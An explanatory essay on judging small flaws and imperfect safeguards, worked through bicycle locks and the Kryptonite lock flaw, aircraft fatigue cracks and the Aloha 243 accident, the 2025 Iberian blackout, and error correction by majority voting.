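# Small flaws and imperfect safeguards: when a defect can be bounded, and when partial protection is better than nothing

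## What counts as a small flaw, a bound and a safeguard

A safeguard is anything people add to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as a lock, a seat belt, a flood wall or a second signature on a large payment. No safeguard works every time, so the people who design, buy or regulate safeguards have to work out how much loss a given weakness can cause, and whether a small weakness leads only to a small loss. They also have to decide whether a safeguard with known weaknesses is still worth its cost. Safety engineering, computer security, probability and decision theory all have methods for parts of these problems.

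A cyclist buying a lock has to ask both how badly it can fail and whether it is worth buying anyway. *The Problem of Bicycle Theft*, a guide for police forces from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that most stolen bicycles were either unlocked or had a lock that took little force to break. It also cites the view that any lock yields to a thief with the right tools and the opportunity, so the cyclist is choosing among locks that some thief can beat.

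The guide's finding is weaker evidence for good locks than it looks, because it covers only stolen bicycles. If most parked bicycles also have poor locks, thieves choosing at random would produce the same figure. The guide reports finding no systematic evaluations of what reduces bicycle theft. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing does mention a scheme in Leuven, Belgium, that included tagging badly locked bicycles. The authorities there claimed that recorded thefts fell 19 percent in its first six months. But the scheme had other elements too, and recorded theft is a poor measure, since victims in a survey of 17 countries reported only 56 percent of bicycle thefts to the police.

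### Flaws, failures and layers

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service, so that the system does not do what they relied on it to do. An error is the part of the system's state that may later lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A fault is the cause of an error, and it is called dormant until it produces one.

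"Flaw" is a slightly broader term than "fault" and means any departure of a system from the assumptions behind the argument for its safety or security, whether or not it has yet caused harm. The definition presupposes that somebody has made such an argument. In *Security Mindset*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, abramdemski explains that a secure system needs a positive argument resting on few assumptions, each very certain, because a designer can go on finding and patching holes forever.

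In the argument for a bicycle lock, the assumptions might be that the cylinder turns only for the right key, that the thief has no tool that cuts the shackle, and that the owner has passed the shackle through the frame and around something fixed. The last assumption is often wrong. In 22 percent of the bicycle thefts at the University of Wisconsin in 1991, the thief left behind only the lock and the wheel it was holding, though the lock may have had no mechanical fault.

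Layers are safeguards placed so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, such as two bicycle locks of different types. The baseline is what would be in place without the safeguard. For a new lock, that could be no lock, an old cable lock, or leaving the bicycle at home and taking the bus, and the lock looks better or worse depending on which of these it replaces. Exposure is how much of the risky activity takes place, here the number of days the bicycle stands in the street.

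### Three senses of "small"

People call a flaw small in three senses. It may be physically or logically small, such as a shallow scratch or one wrong character in a program. It may be rare in ordinary use, because the conditions that trigger it seldom arise on their own. Or it may have caused no harm so far, which describes only its past. A flaw that is small in one of these senses need not be small in the others.

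In September 2004, cyclists learned that a cheap everyday object could open many locks with a tubular cylinder, the type that takes a round key, including one made by the American company Kryptonite. A shop employee showed a reporter how to do it in five seconds, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004).

The flaw was physically tiny. One reader of that blog tried six of the company's locks and could open two, and judging by the keys, the internal pins in those two varied in length by less than two millimetres. The flaw never showed in ordinary use, since an owner with a key has no reason to try anything else. A British cycling magazine had described the method in 1992, but the matter was then forgotten, and in BikeBiz's *What does Kryptonite Corp think about blogging* the company said that its management had not known of it. But the flaw let a thief open the lock, which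 is the most serious failure a lock can have. It also existed in a great many devices, and CNN/Money (2004) reported that the trick apparently worked on vending machines and some ignitions.

Kryptonite put the overall cost of the flaw at about 10 million dollars. It told BikeBiz that the number of theft claims blaming the trick showed "some increase, but not a huge leap". That is the maker's own account, given while lawsuits were pending, and an owner whose bicycle is stolen usually cannot tell how the thief opened the lock. It is at least plausible that the flaw cost the company far more than it cost cyclists. It was also never quite established that the flaw was harmless before 2004. The journalist who wrote the 1992 article had worked with a bicycle thief, so at least one thief knew about it.

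### Bounds and caps

A bound is a justified statement that a flaw no larger than a given size causes a loss no larger than a given amount. Write *L*(*f*) for the loss that a flaw *f* causes, and measure the size of flaws on some scale. A bound is then a function *g* with two properties:

- every flaw *f* of size at most *d* satisfies *L*(*f*) ≤ *g*(*d*);
- *g*(*d*) goes to zero as *d* goes to zero.

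The second property lets an engineer start from the loss she is willing to accept and work back to the precision she needs. If a shop scale misreads by at most *d* grams and cheese sells for 20 dollars a kilogram, the bill is wrong by at most 0.02 × *d* dollars. An error of up to five grams changes the bill by at most ten cents, and a shopkeeper who wants every bill right to within a cent needs a scale accurate to half a gram.

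A bound has two conditions that are easy to miss. First, people must be able to measure the flaw's size before the loss occurs. If size were defined by the damage done, the bound would be true but worthless. Second, a bound covers only a stated kind of flaw. The bound for the scale covers misreadings of a few grams, not a till that puts the decimal point in the wrong place.

Nobody has offered this kind of bound for the tubular lock. Its pins might be slightly better or worse, but the lock either holds or opens, so the owner loses either nothing or the whole bicycle.

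A cap on the loss is a different kind of protection. It is a fixed number *C* such that *L*(*f*) ≤ *C* for every flaw *f*, however large. Watertight compartments in a ship are the standard example. A hole of any size in one compartment floods only that compartment, provided the bulkheads hold. The cap does not shrink with the flaw, so it does not imply that a slightly better hull means slightly less flooding, but it does protect against flaws of unknown size. If the bound *g*(*d*) also holds, the loss is at most the smaller of *g*(*d*) and *C*.

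The reader who tested his six locks also limited how much he could lose to theft. He kept his expensive bicycles locked inside his home, and the one he left outside a baseball stadium had cost 200 dollars fifteen years earlier. However its lock failed, he could lose only that bicycle. On a larger scale, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2003) observes that better isolation of individual power plants stops a blackout from spreading, whatever started it. He was writing a month after an accident cut off power to as many as 50 million people in North America.

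A cap on losses applies to a particular party. Each cyclist could lose at most one bicycle per theft. But Kryptonite had sold all of them locks with the same flaw, with a guarantee of up to 3,500 dollars per stolen bicycle, so the company's total losses were not limited to the value of one bicycle.

### Chance and adversaries

Safety engineering deals mostly with failures caused by chance, wear and honest mistakes, while security engineering deals with failures caused by an adversary who searches for the inputs or conditions that make a system fail. Schneier (1999), in *Why Computers Are Insecure*, describes safety engineering as programming Murphy's computer and security engineering as programming Satan's computer, a phrase he borrows from the security researcher Ross Anderson.

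One example in his 2003 essay is about fire stations. A town can predict roughly how many fires will break out by accident and build enough stations for them. Accidental fires are rare in most industrial countries, but an arsonist can start fires whenever he wants, set off more alarms than the stations can answer, and use any weakness he finds again and again. The second sense of "small" is therefore much less reassuring when there is an adversary. A flaw is rare under ordinary use because its conditions seldom come about by accident, but an adversary can create them deliberately.

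Tests of normal use are weak evidence of security because they sample the conditions an owner meets, while a thief looks for other conditions. Turning a lock cylinder smoothly ten thousand times with its own key doesn't show that it will resist a thief. Schneier claims that no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw, which is too strong if taken literally, since a tester might stumble on one.

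The probability of an attack is also harder to estimate than that of a failure or error. *Schneider on Security* notes that component failures have natural causes, operator errors vary with training and the interface, and design errors vary with the system's size and complexity relative to its developers' skill. Attacks depend on incentives, and nobody has authoritative data on how many succeed, partly because some victims are unable to reveal what happened.

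Safety and security still overlap. Avižienis and colleagues describe the two research communities as converging, and Schneier thinks the defences are largely the same. The difference is in the threat model, a statement of which attackers or hazards a safeguard is meant to stop and which it is not. A thin cable lock is adequate if the threat model is a passer-by without tools, but its thinness becomes a flaw if the threat model includes bolt cutters.

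### Expected harm

The usual way to put a number on a risk is to multiply:

expected harm = exposure × probability of harm per unit of exposure × severity

The policing guide reports that 4.7 percent of bicycle owners in an international survey had had a bicycle stolen, and that an average mountain bike cost between 330 and 400 dollars. If we treat the 4.7 percent as a yearly chance and assume that an owner parks in the street on 250 days of the year, the chance of theft is about 0.019 percent on each of those days. At the midpoint price of 365 dollars, the expected harm is 250 × 0.00019 × 365 dollars, or about 17 dollars a year. An owner who parks outside on half as many days can expect half the harm. The 17 dollars is an average, since about one owner in twenty-one loses a bicycle in a year and the rest lose nothing.

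Some risk scores resemble this formula but do not give an amount of harm. Kinney and Wiruth (1976), in *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management*, a report from the US Naval Weapons Center, multiply scores for likelihood, exposure and consequences. Their consequence score grows with the damage raised to the power 0.4, so a $100 loss scores 1 and a $10 million loss, which is 100,000 times as large, scores 100. The product can help a safety officer decide which hazard to deal with first, but it makes rare catastrophes look milder than an expected-harm calculation would.

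Estimates of exposure can be badly wrong, even though exposure sounds like the easy factor. The same report lists 3,000 Americans a year choking to death on steak and puts the risk at one death per 500 million steaks. These figures can't both be right, because together they imply that the average American eats about 7,000 steaks a year.

### Why the two questions belong together

The yearly value of a safeguard is the expected harm under the baseline, minus the expected harm with the safeguard in place, minus what the safeguard costs per year. Suppose a lock costs 40 dollars and lasts five years, which makes 8 dollars a year, and take the 17 dollars above as the baseline. (For an owner who now uses no lock that is probably too low, because the survey included people who locked their bicycles.)

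| Share of thefts the lock prevents | Harm avoided per year | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | about 15.40 dollars | about +7.40 dollars |
| 50 percent | about 8.60 dollars | about +0.60 dollars |
| 10 percent | about 1.70 dollars | about −6.30 dollars |

Only the lock's failure rate changes from row to row, while the price, the bicycle and the street stay the same, so the failure rate decides whether the purchase makes sense. Nobody can value a partial safeguard without some estimate of its flaws. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault forecasting, which means estimating how many faults are present, how many will appear and what they are likely to lead to. The lecture slide deck *Bounding Insecurity* lists similar questions for software developers: how likely is a flaw, what might it cost, and what would it cost to close now or after the system is in use? Kryptonite paid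 to fix a flaw in locks already in use when it had replacements flown in from the Far East.

When no estimate is available, a cap can partly replace it. The owner of a 50-dollar bicycle may have no idea how often his lock would fail, but he knows that a theft costs him at most 50 dollars. So even a perfect lock at 8 dollars a year pays for itself only if, without it, he would lose a bicycle more often than about once every six years.

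## Cracks in aircraft: a flaw whose growth can be predicted

Like the tubular lock, a metal aircraft part either holds or breaks, so a crack slightly too long does as much harm as one far too long. Yet airlines knowingly fly aircraft that may have cracks, and engineers can usually bound the danger because cracks take time to grow. A fatigue crack lengthens a little each time the load on a part rises and falls, even though no single load comes close to breaking the part. For thousands of flights, the crack can be long enough for an inspector to find but too short to break the part.

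Damage tolerance is the method that makes use of this delay. It has four steps:

1. Engineers assume that the part already has a crack, as long as any that an inspector could plausibly have missed.
2. They predict how fast the crack will grow under the loads they expect.
3. They work out the critical length, at which the part would break.
4. They schedule inspections often enough for someone to find the crack before it gets that long.

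This limits the harm a crack can do, but only for a set time. If a crack is no longer than the assumed one and inspectors look for it on schedule, it will lead to a repair and nothing worse.

### The F-111 and the rules that followed

The US Air Force adopted damage tolerance after losing an F-111, a swing-wing fighter-bomber, in December 1969. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how the left wing came off during a low-level training flight. The aircraft had flown only 107 hours, and the load at the time was less than half the design limit. Investigators found a flaw measuring 23.4 by 5.9 mm in the steel fitting on which the wing pivoted. The flaw dated from manufacture, and inspectors had missed it. It grew only a little in service before the fitting broke.

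Until then the Air Force had followed a "safe-life" policy. Engineers ran a complete airframe through several simulated lifetimes and used the result to decide how long the other aircraft could fly. Such a test shows how long a sound part takes to crack, but not how long a part will last if it already has a crack when it leaves the factory.

The Air Force periodically took each remaining F-111 out of service, chilled it to about −40 °C and put it under load. Steel is more brittle when cold, so a part that survives the test cannot contain a crack above a certain length. Engineers can then calculate the time a crack just below that length would take to become dangerous.

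A 1974 military specification made the approach general by requiring designers to assume cracks even in new aircraft and after inspections that found none. At a bolt or rivet hole in a part designed for slow crack growth, the assumed crack was 1.27 mm long on delivery. After a special inspection in service, designers had to assume a crack reaching 6.35 mm beyond the fastener head, presumably because the head could hide anything shorter.

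The assumed crack also had to stay below the critical length for two inspection periods, or for two design lifetimes if nobody could inspect the part. Wanhill and colleagues point out that civil regulators don't accept uninspected parts on that basis. Damage tolerance became part of civil rules in 1978, according to *Boeing 737-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

### Predicting the growth

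The usual starting point for predicting growth is the Paris law, named after the American engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

- *a* is the length of the crack and *N* the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. For the skin of a pressurised cabin, one flight is roughly one cycle.
- ΔK is the range of the stress intensity factor, a measure of how much the stress around the tip of the crack rises and falls during a cycle.
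- *C* and *m* are constants that engineers measure by growing cracks in samples of the material. For most metals *m* is somewhere between 2 and 4.

ΔK itself depends on the crack's length, through ΔK = YΔσ√(πa). Here Δσ is the swing in stress in the surrounding metal, and *Y* is a number that allows for the shape of the part. A longer crack concentrates stress more, so it grows faster. If every flight loads the part in the same way and *Y* stays constant, the law simplifies to

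da/dN = k × a^(m/2)

where *k* combines all the constants.

When *m* is 2, the crack's growth per flight is proportional to its length, so it grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles in length every 5,000 flights, inspectors can detect it at 4 mm, and the part breaks when it reaches 32 mm. The crack doubles three times between 4 and 32 mm, so inspectors have 15,000 flights in which to find it.

Inspecting every 7,500 flights gives inspectors two chances to find the crack before the part breaks. In the worst case, the crack is just under 4 mm long at one inspection and nobody sees it. It is about 11 mm long at the next inspection and almost 32 mm at the one after, just before the part breaks, so a careful planner would shorten the interval a little. If inspectors miss such a crack one time in ten, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, they miss it both times in one case in a hundred.

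Exponential growth is a reasonable example because some real cracks follow it quite closely. The Royal Australian Air Force used an exponential equation for cracks growing from bolt holes in the wings of its Macchi jet trainers, based on measurements of more than a hundred cracks.

When *m* is larger than 2, the growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling still takes 5,000 flights, the figures are roughly these:

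| *m* | 4 to 8 mm | 8 to 16 mm | 16 to 32 mm | Total flights | Longest interval giving two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 11,000 | 5,500 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 8,750 | 4,375 |

With *m* at 4, an airline that inspects every 7,500 flights can count on only one chance to find a crack. The exponent also affects which improvements are worth paying for. When *m* is 2, doubling the critical length adds 5,000 flights in which to find the crack, and so does using an instrument that detects cracks half as long. When *m* is 4, the better instrument adds 10,000 flights, but no increase in the critical length can add more than 1,250, because the crack is growing so fast by then.

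### What the bound depends on

The calculation depends on a crack growth law, and these laws fit long cracks better than short ones. Wanhill and colleagues call predictions of early growth "highly questionable" because engineers often get them by extrapolating backwards from long cracks. In the joints of pressure cabins, up to 75 percent of the total life could pass before regular crack growth began. In high-performance military aircraft, cracks have begun growing almost at once from defects smaller than 0.1 mm. The safety rules partly avoid the problem of predicting early growth by assuming a starting crack long enough for the ordinary models to apply.

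Damage growth is much harder to predict in carbon-fibre composites, which make up about half the structural weight of a Boeing 787. Designers therefore make composite parts stronger than they would otherwise need to be, so that damage should not grow at all.

Engineers also have to know the load. Since the growth rate depends on the stress swing raised to the power *m*, a load 10 percent higher than expected makes a crack grow 21 percent faster when *m* is 2 and 46 percent faster when *m* is 4. The US Air Force engineer John W. Lincoln gives the example of the T-38 trainer. The training command dramatically changed how it flew the aircraft and did not tell the maintenance engineers, who kept using the old inspection intervals.

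The crack must also spend enough time at a length the chosen inspection can detect. A Boeing 707 freighter that crashed near Lusaka in 1977 had a tail spar with several elements, and the others were meant to carry the load if one broke. But the recommended inspection of the tail took less than half an hour and was probably visual. It would not have revealed a partly cracked element, and once the element had broken completely, the rest did not last long enough for anyone to notice the break.

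Finally, someone has to carry out the inspections competently. After a Macchi trainer lost a wing in 1990, the Australian air force first hoped to keep the fleet safe by inspecting the bolt holes. When engineers took apart the other wing of the crashed aircraft, they learned that the inspections could miss cracks. The air force eventually halved the permitted life of the wings and bought thirty new sets.

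### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots managed to land with the other 94 people on board.

The 737's skin had metal strips called tear straps, which were supposed to stop a running crack and turn it aside, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out gently. Like a ship's watertight compartments, they were meant to limit the damage from a failure. Boeing had designed them for tears up to 40 inches (about a metre) long.

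According to the FAA study, trust in this cap weakened the inspections. Engineers left the thin fuselage skin out of the new inspections they drew up for older 737s under the damage-tolerance rules. They reasoned that a failure there would produce an obvious but harmless flap, so nobody needed to look for cracks. These special inspections therefore offered no protection if the cap failed.

It failed because many small cracks had grown instead of a single leading one. The skin panels overlapped at joints held by adhesive and rivets, and the adhesive was supposed to carry the load. On early 737s the adhesive often bonded poorly. Moisture got in, corrosion forced the layers apart, and the rivets took over the load. The rivet holes had sharp edges, and small cracks grew from many neighbouring holes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded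 that these cracks had quickly linked up into a large one. According to its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), the cracks, the loosened tear straps or both had stopped the skin from flapping open as intended.

The growth law can correctly predict how each of these cracks grows and still be wrong about how long the joint will last. Suppose the rivet holes are 5 mm wide and their centres are 25 mm apart, with a crack on each side of every hole. Once each crack has grown to 10 mm, it meets its neighbour, and a row of twenty holes becomes a crack half a metre long. In the worked example above, a 10 mm crack still had about 8,400 flights to go. The length of the longest crack is no longer a good measure of the flaw's size, because it doesn't account for the cracks on either side.

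The piece of fuselage where the failure began was lost at sea, so the NTSB had to infer this sequence from the rest of the aircraft, the condition of Aloha's other 737s and the known history of the joint. After the accident, a passenger also reported that she had seen a crack in that joint as she boarded but had told nobody.

Other parts of the bound had failed as well. Aloha did its heavy checks every 15,000 flight hours, which looked stricter than the 20,000 Boeing recommended. But cabin cracks grow with the number of flights, and this aircraft's flights had averaged only about 24 minutes. The NTSB found that the airline was letting one and a half times as many flights as it should have go by between inspections. Two of the airline's inspectors had two hours of formal training in crack detection, at the same session. One of them could not explain what signs of corrosion he should look for.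 (If they shared a misunderstanding, a second inspection would have added much less than the one-in-a-hundred figure suggests.)

### Downer's argument about mistaken beliefs

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. The sociologist John Downer thinks this misses something more fundamental. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) and the related article *737-Cabriolet*, he calls the accident an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a technical assumption that turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to believe it beforehand.

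Boeing had tested its assumptions, but it had to choose the tests using its existing theories. Its engineers expected the worst tears to come from broken engine blades, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, without producing a major crack. But the test fuselage was new and properly bonded, and it stood in a dry laboratory. Testing every combination of age, climate and manufacturing defect would have taken decades and hundreds of aircraft. Downer concludes that engineers cannot avoid all such accidents, because they always have to build on theories that may be wrong.

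Downer contrasts these accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow calls "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults happen to combine in a complex system. The same combination is unlikely to recur, so engineers learn little from it. But a false belief about metal affects every aircraft whose design relies on it, and similar accidents will follow until somebody discovers the mistake. He expects more accidents from false beliefs in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience.

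There were warnings before the accident. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. Boeing had asked airlines to inspect the joints for corrosion in 1972 and for fatigue cracks in 1974. Less than a year before the accident, the fatigue specialist Tom Swift had discussed the danger of many small cracks in print. Downer replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, because every working machine has irregularities that turn out to be harmless.

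That answer is more convincing for the 1970s than for 1987. By then Boeing was recommending inspections of all the relevant joints. The FAA required them only at the two joints it thought most likely to crack, although inspectors had already found cracks at others. Neither of those two was the joint that failed, so an airline could have done everything the regulator required and still had this accident, which supports Downer. But an airline that followed Boeing's advice, with competent inspectors, would probably have avoided it. The objection therefore weakens his claim that this accident was unforeseeable more than his general claim that some accidents of this type will happen.

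### What changed after Aloha

Regulators learned from the accident, as Downer says people can from an epistemic accident. Since the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), makers of new designs have had to use full-scale fatigue tests to show that widespread cracking will not occur within the aircraft's design life. Under the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), they must also set a "limit of validity", the number of flights or hours for which the engineering data support the maintenance programme. The 2010 rule covered 4,198 US-registered aircraft, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Finalizes Rule to Prevent Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010).

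Wanhill and colleagues note that the limit is in effect a return to the safe-life approach. Inspectors are unlikely to find tiny cracks before they join, so the regulator restricts how long the aircraft can fly. This is reasonable, but it brings back the weakness that the F-111 exposed, since a life limit based on tests of sound structures may not protect a badly made aircraft. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010), a US Air Force report, also discusses how hard it is to set and validate such limits.

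In 2002 a China Airlines Boeing 747 broke up, killing 225 people, so Downer was already being generous when he wrote in March 2010 that there had never been another incident like Aloha 243. The FAA's *Boeing 747-200* describes a 15.1-inch crack and many smaller ones, most of which had started from scratches left when the tail struck the ground in 1980. A repair plate covered the damage and kept the skin from bulging, so nothing looked wrong from outside.

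In April 2011, a five-foot tear opened in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737 at 34,000 feet. AIN's *NTSB Sheds More Light on Southwest Scare* (2011) reported that investigators found fatigue cracks at 42 or more of the 58 rivet holes along the fracture. Some holes in the fuselage were misshapen and misaligned, which pointed to a manufacturing flaw. The tear was much smaller than Aloha's, but it also involved many cracks along one joint.

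Inspectors have also caught some cases in time. The Flight Safety Foundation lists some of the dozen or so that the FAA discussed in its 2010 rule. In one, maintenance workers in 1998 noticed two cracks coming out from under a joint on a Boeing 727, took the joint apart and found a hidden crack 20 inches (half a metre) long. The inspection succeeded, but the crack had grown to that length before anyone saw it.

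The FAA still uses the limit of validity. In July 2026 it updated its 2011 guidance, *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage*, making only editorial changes. This suggests that the FAA is content with the method, but it is little evidence of how many dangerous cracks the limits have prevented. Even a long run without accidents would be weaker evidence than it looks, as NASA found with the space shuttle's O-rings.

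In January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats this structural failure as a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error, and finds it ominous for that reason. The failure had nothing to do with crack growth, so it does not count against the Paris law. But damage tolerance also depends on people building and inspecting aircraft as the engineers assume they will.

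## How errors add up, multiply or die out over many steps

A row of small cracks opened the cabin of the Aloha aircraft, though one alone would not have. Engineers who know how much harm a single flaw can do still have to work out what happens when a system has thousands of slightly faulty parts, or repeats a slightly inaccurate step thousands of times. The errors may add up, they may grow as they pass from one step to the next, or the system may remove them faster than new ones arrive. A part that errs once in a thousand uses can be good enough in one of these cases and useless in another.

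### Errors that add

Suppose a system has *n* parts, and each fails with probability at most *e*. Then

P(at least one part fails) ≤ *n* × *e*

By the union bound, the probability that at least one part fails is no more than the sum of the parts' individual failure probabilities. The sum can be too high, because it double-counts cases where two parts fail together, but it is never too low. The bound holds whether or not the parts fail independently. With 100 parts that each fail 1 percent of the time, the bound is 100 percent. The true probability is about 63 percent if the failures are independent, and only 1 percent if all the parts always fail together.

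Cryptographers use the same sum to show that a system built from slightly imperfect parts is nearly as secure as an ideal one. They start with the real system and replace its parts one at a time with ideal versions, such as replacing a computer-generated key with a perfectly random one. If each replacement changes an attacker's chance of success by at most *e*, *n* replacements change it by at most *n* × *e*. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument because the systems in between are partly real and partly ideal.

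If a website sets up a million encrypted connections and an attacker has at most a 2^-40 chance of breaking each one (about one in 1.1 trillion), his chance of breaking at least one is at most 1,000,000 × 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 million. To keep that chance to about one in a billion or less, a designer needs a bound of roughly 2^-50 per connection.

The sum is reliable only if *e* describes each part as it works inside the system. If breaking one connection reveals a key that other connections reuse, the others are easier to break than a study of a single connection would suggest. The count also has to include every use, including any that an attacker can trigger. At 2^40 connections the bound reaches 100 percent and is useless, and a service that makes a million connections a second reaches that number in about 13 days.

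When the error is a physical quantity such as a length or a voltage, a further condition is that later steps must not enlarge earlier errors. A hundred floor tiles that are each up to half a millimetre too wide make a row at most 50 mm too long, because a wide tile pushes its neighbours along but doesn't make them wider.

### Errors that multiply

If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor *g*, an error of size *d* becomes

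*d* × *g*^*n*

after *n* steps. A small difference in *g* matters enormously when there are many steps. The table follows a 1 mm error over 100 steps, and also shows the total when every step contributes a new 1 mm error of its own.

| *g* | One 1 mm error, 100 steps later | A new 1 mm error at each of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 1 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 13.8 m | 138 m |

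When *g* is exactly 1, the errors simply add up. When *g* is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each step, and the total never exceeds *e* / (1 − *g*). For example, if *g* is 0.9 and each step adds an error of 1 mm, the limit is 10 mm.

When *g* is above 1, the final error can still be bounded in theory for any fixed number of steps, because a small enough initial error leads to a small final one. But at *g* = 1.1, keeping the error under 1 mm after 100 steps would require setting the starting position to within about 73 nanometres. After another 100 steps, that 1 mm error would grow to nearly 14 metres.

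### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because a rise in voltage caused power plants to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026.

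Reactive power flows back and forth between generators and the network's coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing it that day. These plants also had relays that disconnected them if the voltage got too high. When a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage at its neighbours rose towards the level at which they would trip too.

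ENTSO-E's media briefing *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists three large losses of generation. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 MW near Granada. It lost 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces about a second after that. At 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula's grid began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe, and within two seconds the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

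The second loss was twice the first, but this ratio can't be taken as a growth factor, because some of the later plants might have tripped anyway. The voltage was already rising before the first plant tripped. Large renewable plants had just cut their output by about 500 MW, and most of them ran at a "fixed power factor", meaning that their reactive power was a set proportion of their output. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this cut alone changed the reactive balance by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power), compared with 165 for the Granada trip. In one set of their simulations on an artificial network, up to four plants tripped, but at most two of them did so because earlier trips had removed absorption.

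Albustami and Taha use a better measure of growth. For each trip, they calculate how much the voltage rises at every other plant's relay and divide that rise by that plant's remaining margin, which is how far its voltage is below the level that triggers the relay. If a plant is 4 kV below its limit and a neighbour's trip adds 1 kV, the trip uses up a quarter of the margin. If the plant is only 1 kV below, the same trip disconnects it. So the same grid has a higher growth factor when its margins are smaller.

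Spain had little margin between the highest voltage at which the grid could run and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. POWER reports that Spanish rules let the 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, while plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had relays set to disconnect them below even those limits. Operators also used up some of the margin in the half hour before the collapse, when they cut exports and reconnected lines to damp two episodes of power swinging back and forth across the grid. This stopped the swings, but both measures tended to raise the voltage.

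The grid's means of lowering the voltage were too slow. Operators switched its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel concluded that manual control could not have helped in the last 38 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but failed to stop the collapse, because it is meant to correct a shortage of generation. When the voltage is already too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further.

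The panel found no single cause of the blackout. Several disturbances added together, and the trips then amplified their sum. According to POWER, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia (heavy spinning machinery that slows changes in frequency) would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) accordingly calculates how much fast reserve a grid needs at each location and how quickly it must respond. The collapse stopped at the border, apart from a brief disturbance in south-west France, so the peninsula's isolation capped the loss for everyone else.

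### Errors that are corrected

The simplest way to correct errors is to make three copies of a component and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, and the copies don't tend to fail together, the vote is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong or all three are:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* at 1 percent, the vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, or once in 3,400 votes. Taking a majority of three such votes, which needs nine copies, reduces this to about one in 3.8 million. Voting helps less when the copies are less reliable. With *p* at 10 percent, the vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. At 50 percent, voting makes no difference, and at 60 percent it makes errors more likely, because the majority is usually wrong.

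So far the device that counts the votes has been perfect. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, in which he asked what happens when the correcting machinery is built from unreliable parts as well. Suppose the voter itself gives the wrong output with probability *v*. The error after a vote is then

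*v* + (1 − 2*v*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

If *v* is 1 percent and the copies start with an error of 10 percent, repeated rounds of voting reduce the error to 3.7 percent, then 1.4 percent, and then just above 1 percent, where it stays. If *v* is 20 percent, the same procedure raises the error from 10 percent to 22, 27 and then 31 percent, and eventually the output is no better than a coin toss. Voting can hold the error down only if *v* is below 1/6. Above that, the voters introduce errors faster than the voting removes them.

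Even below that limit, a single output is never more reliable than the last voter. Von Neumann dealt with this by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and accepting the value that a large enough majority of them agreed on. About 1 percent of the wires may be wrong at any moment, but most of a large bundle is extremely unlikely to be wrong at once. He concluded that a machine made of unreliable parts can be as reliable as its builder likes, provided the parts fail less often than some threshold and the builder uses enough of them.

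Quantum computers now provide some of the clearest measurements of such a threshold. Their basic units, called qubits, are very easily disturbed, so engineers spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly run checks that reveal errors without disturbing the stored information. The amount of protection depends on the code distance *d*. A code with an odd distance *d* can correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors, so distance 3 corrects one and distance 5 corrects two. *Discovering correlated error mechanisms* (2026) gives the expected logical error rate as

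ε(*d*) = *C* × Λ^(−(*d* + 1)/2)

where *C* is a constant and Λ is the factor by which the error rate falls each time the distance goes up by two. Λ is roughly the threshold error rate divided by the error rate of the physical qubits. If it is above 1, larger codes are better.

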